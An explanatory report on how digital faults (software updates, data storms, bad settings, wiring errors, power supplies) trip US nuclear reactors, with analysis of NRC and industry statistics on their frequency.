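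The Hatch shutdown also raised a security concern. A computer on the business network could change data in a control system by accident, so an intruder who had taken over that computer might have been able to do it deliberately. Weiss made this point to Krebs, but also said that most cyber events in industrial plants are unintentional. The concern was easier to dismiss at Browns Ferry, where the control network reportedly had no outside connection. There is no sign that the Hatch shutdown was an attack, and the company knows who installed the update and why.

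### Two days offline

Krebs reported that the shutdown lasted 48 hours. Weiss estimated that an unplanned shutdown like this one costs a utility about $1 million a day in replacement power, which would make the total about $2 million. This is a general estimate, not the company's bill. For a reactor producing around 880 megawatts, $1 million a day is about $47 per megawatt-hour, a much more believable electricity price than the $11 implied by Tofino Security's figure for Browns Ferry.

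Repairs, staff time and any period of reduced power after the restart would add to this cost. Still, buying electricity for two days is a modest expense for a large utility. Weiss thought it more important that an automatic shutdown relies on the safety systems, and that "there's always that chance that something could go wrong."

### An unplanned test of the emergency pump

According to the operator's notice to the NRC, the flow from the HPCI system at Hatch oscillated after the system started. Plant staff switched it from automatic to manual control, and the oscillations died down. The operator wrote that all other systems had functioned as required. Phillips later said that the emergency systems performed as designed, without mentioning this minor problem, though the water level did recover.

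HPCI matters most when the reactor is at high pressure and normal feedwater is lost, as happened on 7 March. Its turbine has a control loop that compares the flow of water with a target and adjusts the steam supply to correct any difference. If the loop overcorrects, the flow swings above and below the target. An operator can normally stop the swings by taking manual control, which breaks the loop by holding the demand steady, but this takes up the operator's attention at a busy time.

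On the same date, the NRC recorded a violation involving this system. Water had got into the HPCI turbine's lubricating oil twice, and the plant had not removed all of it. The leftover water corroded the turbine controls, and HPCI was unavailable during the unplanned repairs that followed. The NRC rated the violation as having very low safety significance.

The dates of the trip and the corrosion finding probably match because of how the NRC dates its findings, not because the trip exposed the corrosion. The NRC (2008) announced in April that it had held a special inspection in early March to review the plant's work on HPCI. The system's performance indicator had slipped from green, the best of the NRC's four colors, to white in the second quarter of 2007. The NRC seems to date findings by the end of an inspection or reporting period rather than by the event. On its August list, three entries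 from one team inspection share the date 17 August 2007, and a finding dated September 2007 has a plant tracking number from 2006. The inspectors looking at HPCI may have finished on Friday 7 March.

The plant's tracking numbers also suggest that the corrosion was found before the trip. The contaminated oil has the number 2008100154, and another problem, which the NRC listed in August 2007, has the number 2007107101. If each year's numbers start from 100001, the plant had logged about 7,100 problems by 17 August 2007, or 31 a day. At that pace, it would have logged the oil problem in the first week of January 2008, two months before the trip.

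This makes it unlikely that the shutdown led to the finding, but corrosion may still have contributed to the oscillations. Corroded turbine controls could cause them because a sticking part does not move when the controller first signals it. The controller increases the signal until the part breaks free and moves too far, then reverses the signal, and the part sticks and overshoots in the other direction. Manual control would stop this cycle, but it would also stop oscillations caused by a badly adjusted controller, so the operators' success in steadying the flow does not show whether corrosion was involved. The plant may have repaired all the corrosion by March, or missed some of it. Neither the NRC's finding nor the operator's notice connects the two problems.

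The unit had a history of trouble with this oil system. In an earlier report to the NRC, the operator said that maintenance staff tracing an oil leak had found water in the HPCI lubricating oil. A clogged drain had let water from a small seal leak build up. The NRC's *Problems with HPCI Turbine Oil System* (1980) lists a more serious case at the same unit under the heading of water in the oil. In 1979, the HPCI pump failed to start when signaled.

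If the 1979 failure had recurred in March 2008, the smaller reactor core isolation cooling pump would have had to restore the water level. The fuel would not have been damaged immediately, because decay heat boils the remaining water away far more slowly than full power does, and other emergency systems can add water once the pressure is low enough. But the plant would have had fewer ways left to keep the fuel covered. As far as anyone has reported, no pipe broke and no pump wore out that afternoon. The reactor needed its emergency pumps because of an update to an office computer, and one of those pumps did not run smoothly on its own.

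## By what other routes do digital faults shut reactors down?

At Browns Ferry a data storm froze the pump controllers, and at Hatch a software update reset data that a control system was using. Digital faults can also come from electrical noise, a bad circuit board, a wrong setting, a misplaced wire or a failed power supply. A fault in the protection system usually causes a false-signal trip, while a fault in the control system usually causes a control-fault trip.

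### Electrical noise

Motors, welding equipment, portable radios and lightning can induce unwanted voltages in nearby cables. This electromagnetic interference can distort a measurement on its way to a processor or make the processor malfunction.

A water-level transmitter might send 4 milliamps for a level of 0 inches and 20 milliamps for +60 inches. At the normal level of +37 inches it would send about 13.9 milliamps, and at the trip setpoint of +12 inches it would send 7.2. Interference would therefore have to reduce the signal by about 6.7 milliamps to imitate dangerously low water. A digital system would also have to read the current during the dip, and it takes readings only at intervals. If the processor takes a sample every 50 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond dip has a one-in-five chance of being sampled. When that happens, the processor keeps using the wrong level after the dip ends,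 until it takes the next sample.

Designers can guard against this by requiring, say, three low samples in a row before the channel votes for a trip. A 10-millisecond dip can't produce three. The requirement delays the response to water that really is low by 100 milliseconds, but even with no feedwater, the level in a vessel like Hatch's falls by less than half an inch in that time.

Voting also protects against noise on a single cable, but a strong noise source near an instrument cabinet can disturb several channels at once. In the protection system, this causes a false-signal trip. Noise in the control system can cause a trip only if it lasts long enough to move a pump or valve, and such a trip is classed as a control-fault trip.

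It is hard to know how often interference shuts reactors down. The NRC's 2026 study of digital operating experience summarizes a 1998 report in which interference was the main cause of spurious trips and other unneeded safety actions. But of the 23 hardware failures that the study found in LERs from 2016 to 2023, it attributes only one to the environment, a category that covers both electrical noise and temperature. Better shielding and testing may explain the difference. Interference also leaves no broken part, so some cases may have been recorded under another cause.

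### Wrong readings

A failed sensor, amplifier or converter can also produce a wrong reading. In the protection system, such a fault can trip the reactor on a false signal, as it did on 5 March 2006 at Unit 3 of Palo Verde, a pressurized-water plant in Arizona.

At Palo Verde, two calculators track the position of every control element assembly, a set of control rods that move together. If an assembly is out of line with its neighbors, part of the core may run hotter than expected from the overall power. Each calculator therefore compares the positions, calculates a penalty factor and sends it to all four protection channels. The channels use it to reduce their estimate of a safety margin called the departure from nucleate boiling ratio. This ratio is the heat flow that would cover the fuel with an insulating film of steam, divided by the actual heat flow. If the ratio gets too low, the reactor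 trips.

According to Arizona Public Service's *Licensee Event Report 2006-002-00* (2006), an alarm sounded in the control room at 7:04 a.m. The first calculator's input showed assembly 60 withdrawn 160.6 inches, while the second showed 151.1. The first reading was wrong because an amplifier on a circuit board had failed. The operators completed the alarm procedure and began the one for a faulty calculator, which requires entering codes into the protection channels to mark the calculator as inoperable. Before they could finish, at 7:10, all four channels calculated a low margin and tripped the reactor from full power. The true margin had never approached its limit. Staff replaced the board, and the unit was back on the grid the next day.

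All four channels agreed because they had all received the same wrong penalty. The failed amplifier was analogue, but digital links carried the resulting penalty to every channel.

The same trip signal can reflect a real loss of margin. In February 2018, Palo Verde's Unit 1 also tripped from full power on a low departure from nucleate boiling ratio. According to an NRC event notice, operators found that two reactor coolant pumps had lost power. Less coolant was flowing through the core, so the margin had shrunk. The NRC's 2026 study counts this event as digital-related, though the event notice does not mention a digital fault. The name of the trip signal alone would not distinguish this loss of flow from the bad circuit board that caused the other shutdown.

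A wrong reading in the control system leads to a control-fault trip instead. For example, a feedwater controller that receives a falsely high water level reduces the flow until the true level is low enough to trip the reactor.

### Frozen processors

According to the NRC's study, a single task can crash, get stuck in an endless loop, or respond too early or too late while other tasks on the same processor keep running. If the operating system crashes, every task on the processor stops.

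When a frozen processor leaves the feedwater pumps at their old speed, the reactor trips sooner the further the flow falls short of what it needs. Suppose the pumps are stuck at 90 percent of full flow when the operators raise the reactor to full power. In a vessel like Hatch's, the water level would fall by 0.3 or 0.4 inches a second, a tenth of the rate with no feedwater, and reach the trip setpoint in 60 to 80 seconds. That might give an alert operator enough time to take manual control.

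Protection systems commonly use a watchdog timer to detect a frozen processor. The processor sends the timer a pulse at regular intervals, and if the pulses stop, the timer registers a failure. The designer can make the failed processor's channel vote for a trip. One frozen processor then adds one vote, and a second causes a false-signal trip.

According to the NRC's study, a watchdog timer can fail to act when it should, or act when the computer is working properly. A timer may also miss a stuck task if another task on the same processor keeps sending the pulse. A shorter time limit catches real lockups sooner but makes a brief, harmless delay more likely to count as a failure.

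### Lost communication

Two working processors can still lose communication if the link between them breaks or the network equipment fails. Messages can also arrive late or in the wrong order. One failure in the records that the NRC's study reviews interrupted communication for 36 seconds. If the feedwater pumps stopped for that long, a reactor like Hatch's would trip well before communication returned. In another failure, a device locked itself out of communication after accumulating too many timeout errors.

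Susquehanna Unit 2, a boiling-water reactor in Pennsylvania, lost control of its water level on 9 November 2012. Its digital feedwater and level control system had two network switches, which direct traffic between computers. According to the NRC's inspector guide *Digital Instrumentation and Controls* (2024), a data storm locked up one of the switches, and the operators had to trip the reactor by hand. This was a control-fault trip, because the plant had actually lost control of the water level.

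The NRC faulted the plant for failing to evaluate earlier warnings about data storms. The warnings dated from April 2007, the month of the notice about Browns Ferry, to September 2012.

### Software that follows the wrong rules

Software that runs as its designers intended can still shut down a healthy reactor if they overlooked a situation. This happened on 9 July 2023 at Vogtle Unit 3, a new pressurized-water reactor in Georgia that was still in startup testing.

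The test that day was a load rejection, in which the generator suddenly loses the demand for its electricity. The plant should cut the flow of steam quickly enough to keep the turbine from spinning too fast, without tripping the turbine. Southern Nuclear's *Automatic Reactor Protection System Actuation During Startup Testing* (2023) reports that valves feeding steam to the later stages of the turbine closed and then cycled open and shut, as intended. This lowered the pressure in a moisture separator reheater, a vessel that dries and reheats steam partway through the turbine, but the pressure in the vessel's drain tank did not fall at the same rate.

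The reheater's level instruments determine the water level from a difference in pressure, so the mismatch produced a falsely high reading. The control logic tripped the turbine, as it would if the level were really that high. The turbine trip cut power to the reactor coolant pumps. Coolant flow fell, and the reactor, then at 45 percent power, tripped on low flow.

This was a control-fault trip because the low flow was real, even though the level reading was false. No equipment had been out of service beforehand, and replacing the level instruments with identical ones would not have helped. Southern Nuclear blamed the turbine trip logic, which did not account for the pressure changes that follow a load rejection, and corrected it in software. The test was arguably successful, since it exposed the mistake before the unit entered commercial service.

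### One wrong setting

A single wrong setting can shut down a reactor, just as faulty logic can. River Bend, a boiling-water reactor in Louisiana, tripped from full power on 10 November 2018 partly because a limit in its digital turbine controls was set to 100 percent instead of 103 percent.

Four control valves regulate the steam entering River Bend's turbine. At full power, three are fully open and the fourth is about 30 percent open. If one of the open valves suddenly closes, the fourth should open further to take more steam, while two bypass valves send steam directly to the condenser. A load limit, which operators type into the control system, restricts how far the control valves can open in steady operation.

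According to Entergy's *Reactor Scram due to Turbine Control Valve Failure* (2019), the third turbine control valve closed without warning after all 20 bolts in a coupling failed. Both bypass valves opened fully, but the fourth control valve could not open far enough because the load limit was set too low and stopped it somewhere between 44 and 70 percent open. With the limit set at 103 percent, the valve could have opened fully. Steam backed up, and the reactor tripped on high pressure.

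The operators entered 100 percent because their procedure told them to. The procedure had been wrong since it was revised for a digital upgrade in March 2017, and nobody caught the mistake for 20 months. An automatic check for impossible values would not have caught it either, because 100 percent is a plausible limit.

The third valve at River Bend had closed for the same reason in April 2012, before the upgrade. The other control valves and the bypass valves responded correctly, and the operators stabilized the plant and repaired the valve in a later planned outage. This is good evidence that the plant could cope with losing that valve when the others worked as designed.

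The wrong number was only part of the cause. NRC inspectors faulted Entergy for not doing enough after 2012 to stop the valve from failing again, and said that the repeat failure resulted in the 2018 trip. Strictly, the River Bend shutdown was not spurious, because it began with broken machinery. The digital fault turned a mechanical failure that the plant had once withstood into a trip. The NRC's 2026 study includes both the River Bend and Vogtle trips among its 43 digital-related LERs, so a digital fault was not necessarily the only cause, or the first, of every event on that list.

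### Wiring and configuration mistakes

Susquehanna's digital feedwater system had caused trouble before the data storm. Unit 2 got the system in 2011, and that August a misplaced jumper (a short connection between two points in a circuit) tripped the reactor from full power.

At Susquehanna, at least two of three level channels have to indicate very high water before the main turbine trips. One common way to build such a vote uses three parallel paths, each with two contacts in series:

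- A and B
- B and C
- A and C

The turbine trips when both contacts on any path close. If someone puts a jumper across contact B on the first path, that path needs only contact A to close, so channel A can trip the turbine by itself. Channels B and C still can't, so a technician who tested only those two would find nothing wrong.

The August trip came during the first quarterly test of this function since the upgrade. The turbine tripped as soon as the test reached the first of the three channels. The NRC attributes this to a jumper that had bypassed one of the contacts in the trip logic, which let one channel trip the turbine when two should have been required. The turbine trip then caused the reactor to trip. The water level was not high, but the turbine had actually stopped taking steam, so this was a control-fault trip. A failed sensor on the same channel could have shut the plant down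 at any time since the upgrade.

Configuration mistakes also happen in equipment that isn't digital. Southern Nuclear's *Main Generator Runback Due to High Stator Water Cooling Water Temperature* (2009) describes one at Hatch Unit 2 involving a controller that worked by air pressure. During a refueling outage, maintenance staff misconfigured the controller and its valve, so the valve responded backwards. It was supposed to send the generator's cooling water through heat exchangers when the water got warm. Instead, as the river warmed for the summer, the valve sent all the water around them.

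When the generator overheated on 20 June 2009, the digital turbine controls reduced the turbine's load as designed, but faster than the operators could reduce reactor power. Pressure rose and the reactor tripped. The backwards valve had caused no noticeable harm until the river warmed, just as River Bend's wrong limit had caused none until a valve failed. Tests under ordinary conditions can easily miss mistakes like these.

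### Failed power supplies

Every digital device depends on a power supply, which ages. The NRC's study lists blown fuses, damaged capacitors, worn-out backup batteries and erratic output among power supply failures. Erratic output can be harder to handle than a complete loss of power, because the processor may restart repeatedly or send bad data instead of stopping.

In the protection system, a channel that loses power normally votes for a trip, so losing one power supply should not shut the reactor down unless several channels share it. A shutdown caused this way is a false-signal trip. In the control system, losing a power supply can stop pumps or leave valves uncontrolled, causing a control-fault trip, as when a blown fuse cut off Hatch's feedwater in 1988.

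More recently, Davis-Besse, a pressurized-water reactor in Ohio, tripped on 8 July 2021 after the failure of an uninterruptible power supply, a device meant to keep equipment running when the normal supply is interrupted. An NRC table of accident precursors, events that could have been a step toward core damage, also lists actuations of the system that responds to broken steam and feedwater pipes. The table does not give the order of events, so the type of trip cannot be determined from it.

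The NRC estimated that the events at Davis-Besse had about a 3 in a million chance of leading to core damage. Its estimate for the loss of outside power at the Waterford plant during Hurricane Ida, the following month, was 5 in 10,000, more than 150 times as high. The Davis-Besse trip is not among the 43 digital-related LERs. The researchers may not have counted a power supply as digital equipment, or their keyword search may have missed the report.

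### What to do when a reading goes missing

Many of these faults leave a processor without a reading it needs. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it should then trip the reactor, keep using the last good value, switch to another sensor or alert a person.

The loss of a water-level signal does not show whether the level is steady or falling. For example, if the normal level is +37 inches and the trip setpoint is +12, the water may still be steady at +37 when the signal disappears, or the feedwater may have just failed, in which case the level is falling by 3 inches a second and will reach +12 in about 8 seconds.

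| Response | If the water is steady | If the water is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Trip at once | False trip | Trip, about 8 seconds early |
| Hold the last value, +37 | No trip | Missed trip, unless the signal returns |
| Switch to a second sensor | No trip, if that sensor is right | Trip at +12, if that sensor is right |
| Alert an operator | No trip, unless the operator chooses one | Trip when the operator acts |

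If the reactor trips as soon as the signal is lost, it never keeps running through a real loss of water, but it also shuts down every time the signal fails. A signal that drops out twice a year causes two false trips a year.

Holding the last value avoids those trips, but the danger grows with the time the signal stays missing. Suppose the signal drops out twice a year and the plant really loses its feedwater once every ten years, at times unrelated to the dropouts. If each dropout lasts 10 seconds, a real loss of feedwater would begin during one about once in 16 million years. If each dropout goes unnoticed for a month, that would happen about once in 60 years. A reasonable compromise is to hold the value for a second or two and then trip, since the water level would fall by at most 6 inches in two seconds.

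This calculation does not hold if a single fault can both remove the signal and stop the feedwater. Every such fault would cause a missed trip, however rare the two problems are separately. The obvious place to look for such faults is in equipment that shares a power supply or a processor.

Switching to a second sensor is often the best choice in the table when the first signal has clearly been lost. It works less well when the first signal is present but wrong, because a disagreement between two sensors does not show which is right. At Palo Verde, the two calculators' readings differed by 9.5 inches, and the protection channels used the one that made the core look worse, which caused a false trip. If the channels had been designed to use the more reassuring reading, a fault in the other calculator could have hidden a real misalignment.

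A third sensor helps a great deal because the controller can then use the middle reading. If the three sensors read +37, +37 and 0, the middle value is still +37. The average would be about +25, and a feedwater controller using that figure would pump in water that the vessel did not need. Marking the zero as bad, so that the program ignores it, would be even better than taking the middle value.

An alarm lets an operator use judgment, but responding takes time. If the water is falling by 3 inches a second, an operator who needs 30 seconds to understand the alarm and trip the reactor will trip it with the water at −53 inches. If the operator needs a minute, the water will be at −143 inches, only about 7 inches above the top of the fuel in a reactor like Hatch's. Backup pumps would have started by then if their own level sensors were working. Alarms are much better suited to slow changes, though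 at Palo Verde even six minutes was not enough for the operators to take the faulty calculator out of use.

Operators also have to know which readings to trust. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, covers how control-room displays can help staff notice and manage faults in the digital equipment itself. The agency had already added the resulting guidance to its design guidelines in 2020.

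A protection system with several channels can lose one without tripping the reactor. In a two-out-of-four scheme, the system can count the missing channel as a vote to trip, so that any one of the remaining three can trip the reactor. It can also ignore the missing channel, so that two of the remaining three must agree. Ignoring it makes a false trip less likely and a missed trip more likely.

### The rule for protection systems

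US regulations strongly favor protection systems that err toward false trips. Under General Design Criterion 23, one of the NRC's basic design requirements for nuclear power plants, a protection system must fail into a safe state if it is disconnected, loses its electricity or compressed air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam or radiation. The designer may choose a different state only after showing that it is acceptable on some other defined basis. Criterion 20 adds that protection systems must start whatever equipment is needed to keep the fuel within its design limits.

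Two recent failures at Hatch Unit 1 show how equipment can fail into a safe state. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 06, 2025* (2025) describes a failed battery charger that cut off one of the unit's direct-current supplies. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for January 02, 2026* (2026) describes an electrical fault that tripped a breaker and cut off an instrument supply, twice in two days. In both cases, the loss of power actuated some of the valves that seal off the containment, although there was no release to contain. The reactor was at or near full power, and the plant's operator reported no trip.

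The safe state for the control rods is almost always a trip, but the choice is less simple for other equipment. Some plants can spray water inside the containment to lower the pressure after an accident, but starting the spray needlessly would soak equipment. A designer may therefore have good reason to keep it off when its controls lose power, and the criterion's alternative wording allows this.

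The criterion does not apply to ordinary control systems, where most of the trips described above began. These systems often have no clearly safe state to fail into. Stopping a feedwater pump when its controller freezes may protect the pump, but it deprives the reactor of water. Leaving the pump at its last speed works only until the reactor's power changes. Either choice can lead to a control-fault trip.

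The criterion is also of limited help when a wrong number is believable. Equipment can be built to detect a dead power supply or a cut cable, but a reading of 160.6 inches does not look like a failure. At Palo Verde the error happened to make the core look worse than it was, and the reactor shut down. A similar fault could have made a misaligned assembly appear to be in its proper place. A default for missing data would not have helped, because no data would have been missing. Catching the misalignment would have depended on the second calculator.

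## How often do digital faults shut reactors down?

Digital faults shut down US reactors two or three times a year, according to the best recent count. It comes from the NRC's 2026 study of digital operating experience, for which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory searched the licensee event reports (LERs) that US plants filed from 2016 to 2023.

### Nineteen trips in eight years

The researchers searched the LER database for words such as "digital", "software", "microprocessor" and "PLC", and found 206 candidates. They read each report and discarded those that did not involve digital systems. That left 43, or 2.7 percent of the 1,580 LERs from those years. The researchers classified 23 of these as hardware failures and 20 as software failures.

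The study attributes only 5 of the 23 hardware failures to aging, wear or other faults inside a component, compared with 8 to design, manufacture or installation and 7 to human error. All 20 software failures came from design, logic, settings or procedures. Faults like these probably don't occur at a steady rate, because they are most likely to surface soon after someone installs or changes a system.

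The study attributes 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips in the period, or 5.6 percent, to digital failures. That is 2.4 a year on average, out of about 42 trips a year from all causes. The US had roughly 95 working reactors, so a typical one would trip about once every two years for any reason and about once every 40 years because of a digital fault.

Even if the researchers classified every trip correctly, they counted only 19, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.7 a year. Plants must file an LER after an unplanned trip, so the total number of unplanned trips is fairly reliable, but a keyword search finds a digital cause only if the plant's report uses the words searched for. Liu and colleagues also say that borderline cases required judgment, and they give no measure of how often two reviewers would have agreed. The inclusion of River Bend's 2018 trip and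 the omission of Davis-Besse's suggest that the count could be too high or too low.

The number of reports also varied widely between plants, which an average doesn't show. In the study's list, River Bend filed 7 of the 43 reports and Waterford filed 4, while most plants filed none. River Bend may have had more digital equipment than other plants, more failures by chance, or staff who described failures more fully.

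Digital turbine controls account for 21 percent of the digital-related events in the study and digital feedwater controls for 19 percent, compared with 7 percent for the reactor protection system. The study does not separate false-signal trips from control-fault trips, but if the 19 trips follow roughly the same pattern, control-fault trips were more common.

### A rising share of fewer reports

Digital-related events rose from 1.37 percent of all licensee event reports (LERs) in 2016 to 5.56 percent in 2023, mostly because plants filed fewer reports overall. Plants filed 364 LERs in 2016, of which 5 were digital-related, and 144 in 2023, of which 8 were. If they had filed 364 again in 2023, those 8 would have been 2.2 percent of the total.

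The increase from 5 to 8 is also too small to be good evidence of a rising rate. The annual counts from 2016 to 2023 were 5, 3, 8, 3, 4, 7, 5 and 8. If the underlying rate had been the same in the first and last years, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 5 and 8 more than half the time. The researchers did not test the trend for statistical significance.

Three of the eight reports from 2023 came from the new Vogtle Unit 3. Without them, the count for 2023 is five, the same as in 2016. New reactors rely heavily on digital controls and must undergo startup testing, so a few more new reactors could raise the national count even if older plants filed no more reports than before.

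The annual digital share of trips is just as unstable, ranging from about 2 percent to 11 percent, with the peak in 2018. At about 42 trips a year, one more digital-caused trip raises the share by more than two percentage points.

### The industry's own database

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the US nuclear industry set up to promote safety, keeps a separate database of equipment problems, including many too minor for an LER. The Idaho researchers started with 2,104 records from 1997 to 2023 that carried a code for digital, cyber or instrumentation conditions, and identified 636 as potentially digital-related, or about 24 a year.

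Most of these events are not shutdowns. Radiation monitors account for 171 of them, and plant process computers, which collect and display data, account for another 167. This equipment mainly gives information to the staff, so its failure does not usually disturb the reactor. Digital turbine control accounts for only 7 events, or about 1 percent, although it has the most events in the LERs. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the most frequent failures as the most important for safety.

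The database also has little information on causes. Of the 489 events that involved hardware, 433 have no known cause, as do 109 of the 178 that involved software (31 events involved both). Aging is the most common known cause of hardware failure, with 33 events, but it may not be the most common cause among the 433 unexplained events.

The annual number of events peaked at 57 in 2001 and fell to 2 in 2023. The NRC's study suggests that better design and maintenance may have contributed to the decline. But plants filed eight digital-related LERs in 2023, and a database with a broader scope should contain at least that many events. Missing or differently coded records are a more likely explanation for at least the last part of the decline. *Digital Instrumentation & Controls Study with Operating Experience Data* (Ma and Liu, 2023) reports that INPO added its codes for digital equipment only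 in 2011. Someone must therefore have applied them to the older records later.

### Earlier counts

Researchers have been counting digital failures in LERs since the early 1990s, with very different results:

| Period | Digital-related events | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | 79 | 20 |
| 1994–1998 | 446 | 89 |
| January 2005 – May 2016 | 97 | 9 |
| 2016–2023 | 43 | 5 |

The reported figures rise fourfold in the mid-1990s and then fall tenfold because the researchers used different search terms and counted different things, not because digital equipment got worse and then better.

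The count for 1990 to 1993, which the NRC's 2026 study summarizes, drew 79 events from more than 200 search results. Of these, 30 were attributed to software, 25 to the way people used or designed the controls and displays, 15 to electromagnetic interference and 9 to random component failure. A later analysis, in a 1998 report, put 24 of 62 events from the same years in a category that combines spurious trips with unneeded starts of other safety equipment. Interference caused only 4 of those 24, fewer than human error, software or hardware. This fits poorly with the report's description of interference as the main cause of such events.

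The count for 1994 to 1998, in *A Study of Nuclear Power Plant Events That Involve Instrumentation and Control* (Jackson and Brill, 2000), used a much broader definition. It included a wide range of human errors, as well as external events that upset digital equipment. In many cases, plants missed safety tests because the scheduling software did not warn anyone of the deadline. In another case, an electrical fault in a freight elevator's brake disturbed a microprocessor in a circuit breaker, which tripped the reactor.

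Jackson and Brill say that digital failures caused about 9 percent of reactor trips, but they count 60 digital-related trips out of 484, which is 12 percent. They also say that about 13 percent of their 446 digital-related reports involved a trip, which fits the count of 60, so the 9 percent is probably the mistake.

The earlier figure of 12 percent and the later one of 5.6 percent are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the digital share of trips has halved. A narrower definition would have reduced the earlier figure by an unknown amount. Total trips at US reactors also fell, from about 97 a year in the 1990s to about 42 a year from 2016 to 2023. If digital faults had caused 2.4 trips a year in both periods, their share would have risen from 2.5 to 5.6 percent simply because total trips fell.

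For the 2005 to 2016 count, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed 618 LERs and confirmed 97 as digital-related, including 18 possible or confirmed common-cause failures. Their search is the closest in method to the 2026 study, but the two teams used different keywords and judged for themselves what to include. The fall from about nine events a year to five might reflect better equipment, fewer reports of all kinds or stricter screening.

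Two other reviews help show where the failures occur, but not how often. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, examined 322 US digital events from 1987 to 2006 and found that 273 were in equipment that was not safety-related. A European review selected 25 events from 82 reports for 2013 to 2018. Eight of the 25 involved turbine controls and five involved feedwater controls, often with a reactor trip.

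### Do digital systems cause fewer trips than analogue ones?

Analogue controls failed too, so a count of digital failures cannot show whether plants would have done better to keep them. Thomas, Whaley and Federico (2012), in *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control*, report that nearly 40 percent of trips at Westinghouse-designed plants from 1979 to 1985 were connected in some way with feedwater control. All three work for Westinghouse, which sells digital replacements, but the figure comes from industry data and covers a period when most feedwater controls were analogue.

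They also explain that analogue controls were vulnerable because a signal typically passed through a chain of modules, any one of which could disrupt the plant if it failed. If a chain has 20 modules and each has a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is about 9.5 percent. With four modules, it would be about 2 percent. According to EPRI Journal (2020), Exelon, a large plant owner, also cut the number of components in the affected systems by 80 percent when it replaced thousands of analogue circuit cards with a digital system. The gain in reliability may be smaller than the example implies, because each remaining component does more. For instance, one digital controller may run both feedwater valves and both feedwater pumps.

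Automation can also prevent trips caused by human mistakes. At the McGuire and Catawba plants in the Carolinas, operators used to adjust the water level by hand at low power, which sometimes caused a trip. Digital systems have replaced this manual work. *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), describes automatic control at low power as one of their main benefits.

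Digital equipment in the protection system can check its own inputs. Power Magazine reports that the new digital system at the Oconee plant in South Carolina can detect a faulty sensor and avoid tripping the reactor because of it. This should prevent some trips caused by false signals, but not when the wrong reading is believable, as it was at Palo Verde.

In August 2009, EPRI's Robert Austin hypothesised to an NRC advisory committee that digital controls are more reliable than the analogue circuits in many US plants and that their failures have no worse consequences. The transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009), also records his point that very few plants, and perhaps none, had gone back to analogue controls after installing digital ones. This is reasonable evidence that owners are satisfied, but they might keep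 a digital system even if it trips the plant slightly more often, because it is cheaper to maintain or because nobody makes the analogue parts any more.

Charles Brown, a member of the committee, agreed that digital equipment drifts less and can test itself. But he said it would not be reliable without redundancy, independent channels, predictable behavior and simple software, and that independence was becoming harder to confirm in the designs he saw. Austin accepted that digital systems are more reliable only "when correctly applied".

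### What the trip records show

Reactor trips became much less common while digital controls were spreading. NEI says the industry spent about 20 years installing them in turbine, feedwater and other non-safety systems at most US plants. Three of the studies give trip totals for the US fleet:

| Period | Trips | Trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 484 | 97 |
| January 2007 – June 2012 | 383 | 70 |
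| 2016–2023 | About 340 | 42 |

The middle row comes from Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*. The studies may define a trip slightly differently, and the number of reactors fell slightly, but neither is likely to explain a drop of more than half. The drop makes it hard to argue that digital controls have made reactors much less dependable overall.

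The improvement may not be due to digital controls, because plants were also changing many other things. For example, Westinghouse plant owners began a program in the 1980s to reduce trips. According to Thomas and colleagues, they first widened the gap between normal water levels and the trip setpoints, then improved procedures, training and displays, and only afterwards worked on the automatic controls. Any of these steps could have reduced trips.

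Feedwater controls were still causing trips after many of the upgrades. Quinn and colleagues judged that a better design or process might have prevented 96 of the 383 trips. The feedwater control system caused 26 of these, 22 through the failure of an electronic component. Operators were controlling the feedwater by hand, or tried to, in 16 of the 26. Protection systems caused another 16 of the 96, mostly during maintenance or testing. Quinn and colleagues do not separate analogue from digital equipment, so it is unclear whether most of the 22 electronic failures were in old analogue controls, which would be an argument for upgrading, or in digital replacements, which would mean the upgrades had not solved the problem.

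Data from individual upgrades are not much more helpful. At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, Exelon replaced the analogue turbine controls on Unit 1 in spring 2014. *Limerick BWR Turbine Control and Protection System Upgrade Success* (Tang, Pietryka and colleagues, 2015) reports that electronics had accounted for about 60 percent of the generation lost to failures of turbine control systems, which was a good reason to replace them first. To save money, Exelon left some sensors and other field devices in place, despite knowing that a single failure among them could cause trouble. The "success" in the title refers mainly to completing the project on schedule. One year of operation would have been far too short to show a change in the trip rate.

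EPRI's estimates of the benefits of digital upgrades are predictions. EPRI's *Improving Reliability Through Digital Feedwater Level Control* lists fewer potential trips among the benefits of an upgrade and values the combined benefits at $1 million to $5 million a year. EPRI's *Improve Equipment Reliability and Performance by Implementing a Digital Turbine Control System* gives the same range for replacing an aging turbine control system, but says the savings depend on how reliable the old system was. The old system's reliability also complicates any comparison of trips before and after an upgrade, because owners have the most reason to replace a system that has recently caused several trips. If some of those trips were bad luck, the plant would probably have had fewer in the following years even with its old controls.

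The choice of years also affects the comparison. Jackson and Brill found 133 digital-related reports in 1994 and between 67 and 88 in each of the next four years. They suggested that startup and learning problems after a wave of upgrades might explain the peak. At River Bend, for example, the wrong load limit contributed to a trip 20 months after the upgrade. Counting only the first two years after an upgrade could make digital controls look worse than they will be over their lifetime, but excluding those years would leave out problems caused by changing systems.

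A mature digital control system probably trips a reactor less often than the aging analogue system it replaced. There are good engineering reasons to expect this, and the fleet's record is at least consistent with it. But much of the favorable evidence comes from companies that sell or buy the upgrades, and none of these sources measures the difference in how often the two kinds of system trip reactors.

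### The missing data

Researchers lack suitable data to convert the failure counts into failure rates. They would need to know how many devices were in service, for how long, and how often each had to act. Ten failures a year would be a poor record for 100 controllers but a good one for 10,000. According to the NRC's study, INPO's database records operating hours and demands for equipment such as pumps and valves, but not for software. Researchers could use the operating hours of the pump that a program controls, but this would leave out all the software that never had a recorded failure.

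Event records also leave out successes, because a plant files no report when its new controller handles a disturbance that the old one could not have handled. EPRI acknowledged that its collection of events included several failures of digital feedwater controls but few of the upgrades that had reportedly made plants more reliable.

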